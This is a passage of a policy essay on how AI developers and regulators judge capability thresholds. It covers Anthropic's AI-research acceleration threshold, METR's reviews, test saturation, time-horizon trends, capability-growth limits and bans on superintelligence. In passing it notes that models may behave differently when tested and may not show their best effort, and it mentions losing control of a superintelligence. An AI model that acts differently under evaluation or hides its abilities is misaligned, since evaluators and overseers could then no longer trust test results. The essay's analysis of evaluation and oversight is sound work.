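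METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with that range.

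Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's own example shows why. If computing power still triples each year, an 81-fold gain requires methods to become 81/3 = 27 times as efficient. That is three years' worth of normal improvement in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour *L* and experimental computing power *E* matter equally, then

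speed of improvement ∝ √(*L* × *E*),

so tripling the speed without more experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra put the necessary increase at four to nine times, and raised it to about ten because the easiest improvements run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a figure of about 12. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra called the estimate very uncertain.

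On 9 November, Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner quotes the card's conclusion that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this statement on its forecasts for later models and its general pace of improvement, not on results from its current models.

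These statements are compatible, because the system card assessed a single model and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expectations is useful because test scores reveal faster progress only after the faster research has happened. By contrast, Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only when use of a model has already sped up progress, although the company sets earlier "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level.

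At the threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research and systematic tests for harmful tendencies in its models. It also calls for logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, and for reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but it has not committed to following them unless its competitors do too. The policy also has special rules for models that cross this threshold, which it calls "highly capable". On a literal reading, those rules might not yet apply to any model, because Anthropic based its decision on models it had not yet built. The company wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

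### Four inferences from a test

Decisions like this one involve inferring ability from success, inability from failure, future results from past ones, and real-world harm from a test score.

If a system does something, it can do it. Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931, so it was able to, and a theory of how it works would not make this any more certain. Testers only have to rule out other explanations, such as a leaked answer, human help or a faulty scoring program. One success does not show that the system can succeed reliably, but someone with bad intentions may not need reliability. A person who can recognise a correct result and try 100 times, with a 5% chance each time, will succeed at least once with probability

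1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Failing a test is much weaker evidence than passing one. If a model fails 30 independent attempts at a task, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 10%. A failure also shows inability only if the test drew out the model's best effort. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable tools and extra computing time during tests, because others may work harder than its testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It makes an exception for AI research, where no outsider is likely to put in much more effort than Google does, and also considers how much its models have sped up its own work.

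The test must also cover the relevant cases. KataGo beat every professional who played normally, but those games rarely contained the rings of stones it misjudged. Models may also act differently when someone is testing them.

A mechanistic theory would help most with this inference from failure to inability. It could show whether a model lacks an ability or has one that the test did not bring out, as Nanda and colleagues did for a tiny network that learned to add. Without such a theory, testers can search for successes, let independent teams do the same, and train a copy of the model on the task to see how quickly it improves. They can also check whether the model fails by a wide margin. If it cannot follow a basic laboratory procedure even with expert help, it probably cannot manage a harder one that includes the same steps.

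Forecasting capabilities requires a stable trend. Anthropic once required its tests to include a safety margin for a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods. It dropped the requirement in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support confident predictions about how large the margin should be. A mechanistic theory could strengthen a forecast by explaining what drives the trend and what would disrupt it. Without one, developers can partly compensate by testing often and publishing forecasts that others can later check against the results. They can also track several indicators that would go wrong for different reasons, as experimenters did when they measured temperatures too high for mercury thermometers.

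The step from a test score to harm requires a causal account. A model may answer questions about viruses better than most experts, but a would-be attacker also needs materials, practical skill and a way past other people's defences. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance to 90% on two of the steps, the total becomes

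0.9² × 0.5³ ≈ 10%.

If it did so on all five, the total would be 59%. A written test could give the same excellent score in either case, because it may not show which steps the model helps with.

A theory of the model's internal workings would do little to settle this, since most of the missing facts concern people, laboratories and defences. Testers can instead measure directly how much AI helps by asking novices to attempt a harmless task with similar steps and giving a random half of them access to AI. Someone still has to argue that the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, which is the problem of validity applied to a whole scenario.

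### How quickly a test runs out

The time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time, gives an idea of how long a set of test tasks stays useful. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours that were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the hardest task in a set takes a skilled person 40 hours, a system on this trend will complete it half the time after

3.6 × log₂(40/27) ≈ 3.6 × 0.57 ≈ 2.0 months.

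A developer who argues that a model is safe because it usually fails the hardest task could therefore make that argument for only about two more months. The task set would remain useful for longer as a test of reliability, because the 80% horizon, with the slope assumed earlier, is about 6.8 hours and would take about nine months to reach 40 hours.

Adding an 80-hour task would extend the argument by only 3.6 months. If designing new tasks and timing engineers on them takes six months, the hardest task would need to take about 86 hours (27 × 2^(6/3.6)), or more than two working weeks, just to match the best system when the set is ready. If horizons began to double twice as fast, which is the kind of change the thresholds for AI research are meant to detect, the original set would last only one month.

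Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. On METR's trend, horizons grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six, so a report could be badly out of date before the next one appears, although Anthropic publishes separate analyses of much more capable models in between. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had already saturated, so they could no longer show whether a stronger model was closer to the threshold.

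### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

When a company has no suitable tests left, it can look at the work its models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings used to calculate these figures.

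It is unclear what 26% of research means, because the figure depends on how Anthropic divides the work into pieces and how much it counts each one. For example, a researcher might spend a week choosing a question and an afternoon running the experiment. If Claude leads only the experiment, its share is large when measured by lines of code, smaller by hours, and perhaps negligible by importance.

The raters may also share Claude's blind spots or give it too much credit. Suppose they correctly identify all the work that Claude led but wrongly credit it with 10% of the work that people led. If *t* is Claude's true share, then

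*t* + 0.1(1 − *t*) = 0.26, so *t* ≈ 0.18.

But the same error would have produced a figure of at least 10% in February, when the actual figure was below 1%. A constant error of this size therefore cannot explain the rise. The rise could still come from an error that grew, for example if newer models did the later ratings and were more generous. To check, Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings, and have the same model rate the work from both months.

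Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would not show how close Anthropic was to either version of its threshold. Replacing all researchers would require a share near 100%, including the hardest work. Doubling the rate of progress might require much less than 26% if Claude did the work that had been slowing everyone down, or much more if people remained the bottleneck.

The trend is also hard to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's forecast from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures gives a share of about 51% by February 2027. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds grow by the same factor every six months, gives about 92%. Both curves fit the two figures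 perfectly, so the figures give no reason to prefer one.

### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). For most thresholds, regulators only need to know whether a model's capability is above a set level, but to limit growth they would also need to compare the sizes of capability gaps between models.

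Suppose the law allowed an increase of 10 points a year on an index like Epoch's. A developer whose best model went from 150 to 158 would comply. But if each point above 150 were rescaled to 1.5 points, the index would be equally accurate, and the same model would score 162, which is over the limit. Regulators could fix one version of the index in advance, as Mach would have fixed one liquid as the standard for temperature. The rule would then be clear, but it might allow large increases in danger at one point on the scale and forbid small ones at another.

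Time horizons avoid part of this problem because hours are a ratio quantity, so a rule could forbid a developer's horizon from more than doubling in a year. But the horizon depends on the set of tasks, and a developer could slow the growth of the official figure by neglecting those tasks while improving at others. A limit on the growth of training computation would be easier to check but would not restrict gains from better methods.

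Regulators could also slow development using an ordinal scale, which does not need equal steps. They could rank tasks by level of concern and require a developer to wait a minimum time, perhaps six months, after first succeeding at one task before using a model that succeeds at the next. Choosing the tasks would still require judgement, and a bad choice could leave a dangerous jump between two neighbouring tasks, but people could argue about particular tasks instead of the shape of a curve.

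Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. On METR's trend, the time horizon would double five times in that period, so a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 864 hours, or more than 21 working weeks. A limit based on today's tests would probably need new tests before it took effect.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is similar to Bostrom's definition. That description is clear enough for a political demand, since people can object to building such a machine without knowing exactly which systems would qualify.

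A law needs a boundary that inspectors can find before the machine exists, but definitions of superintelligence describe finished systems. Genewein and colleagues conceded that a test of their definition would need thousands of experts for years. If the worry is that people could lose control of a superintelligence, a test that identifies one only after someone has built it comes too late. Until it built one, a developer could also truthfully say that its current model is worse than people at some task, and argue that the model is therefore legal.

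Lawmakers could instead limit the computation used in training, which comes earlier and is easier to check. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations. Inspectors can count chips and estimate how long they ran. But better methods weaken any fixed cap. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer can get the same result with a tenth of the computation after about 2.1 years. If it improves 27-fold each year, that takes just over eight months. Regulators would have to lower the cap as methods improve, and to decide how far, they would need to measure what models can do with a given amount of computation.

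Another option is to prohibit particular abilities that fall well short of superintelligence, such as the ability to replace a company's AI researchers. This gives inspectors something definite to test and leaves a margin for error, but it also forbids some systems that would have been harmless. To show that a model is legal, a developer has to infer from the model's failure on tests that it lacks the prohibited ability. A mechanistic theory would help most with this inference.

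People can therefore prohibit superintelligence without a mechanistic theory of it, but they have to choose a proxy and explain why stopping at that point would prevent the harm. Even people who agree on what superintelligence is may disagree about the proxy, because they expect superintelligence to be reached in different ways.

### Thresholds set by judgement

Anthropic originally planned to specify its tests in advance. In 2024 it began instead to require an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Google DeepMind likewise acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing.

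The November decision shows what judgement can add. A fixed rule requiring a measured factor of two would not have triggered safeguards at 1.97, even though the shortfall was far smaller than the measurement error. Because the policy allowed for expectations, Anthropic could act before the figures were conclusive. Judgement also lets a developer consider evidence from outside the official tests, such as a model's unexpected success at a task.

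The same freedom lets a company explain away evidence it would prefer to ignore. A developer that decides when it has reached its own threshold also bears the cost of the safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, welcomes several changes but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how such judgements can go wrong. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) objected that the survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating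 it. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

Companies can also change thresholds that they set by judgement. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its research threshold to make clear that it meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity. In July it revised the wording again, so that AI would not cross the threshold if it greatly sped up research while other factors kept the overall rate constant. The company noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes make sense because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change improves the definition or merely suits the company, especially when its models are approaching the threshold.

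Outside review can limit this problem if the reviewers see the evidence. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their work. That danger is real, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A government evaluator with a legal right to the data could check both judgements without publishing anything.

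Fixed tests and judgement can also be combined. A developer could agree in advance that certain results, such as a measured factor of 1.5, would automatically trigger a review by outsiders with full access, who would judge whether safeguards are due. The fixed figure would only have to be reached early enough to give the reviewers time to work, so it would not need to mark the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous. The developer could not prevent the review by reinterpreting the results.
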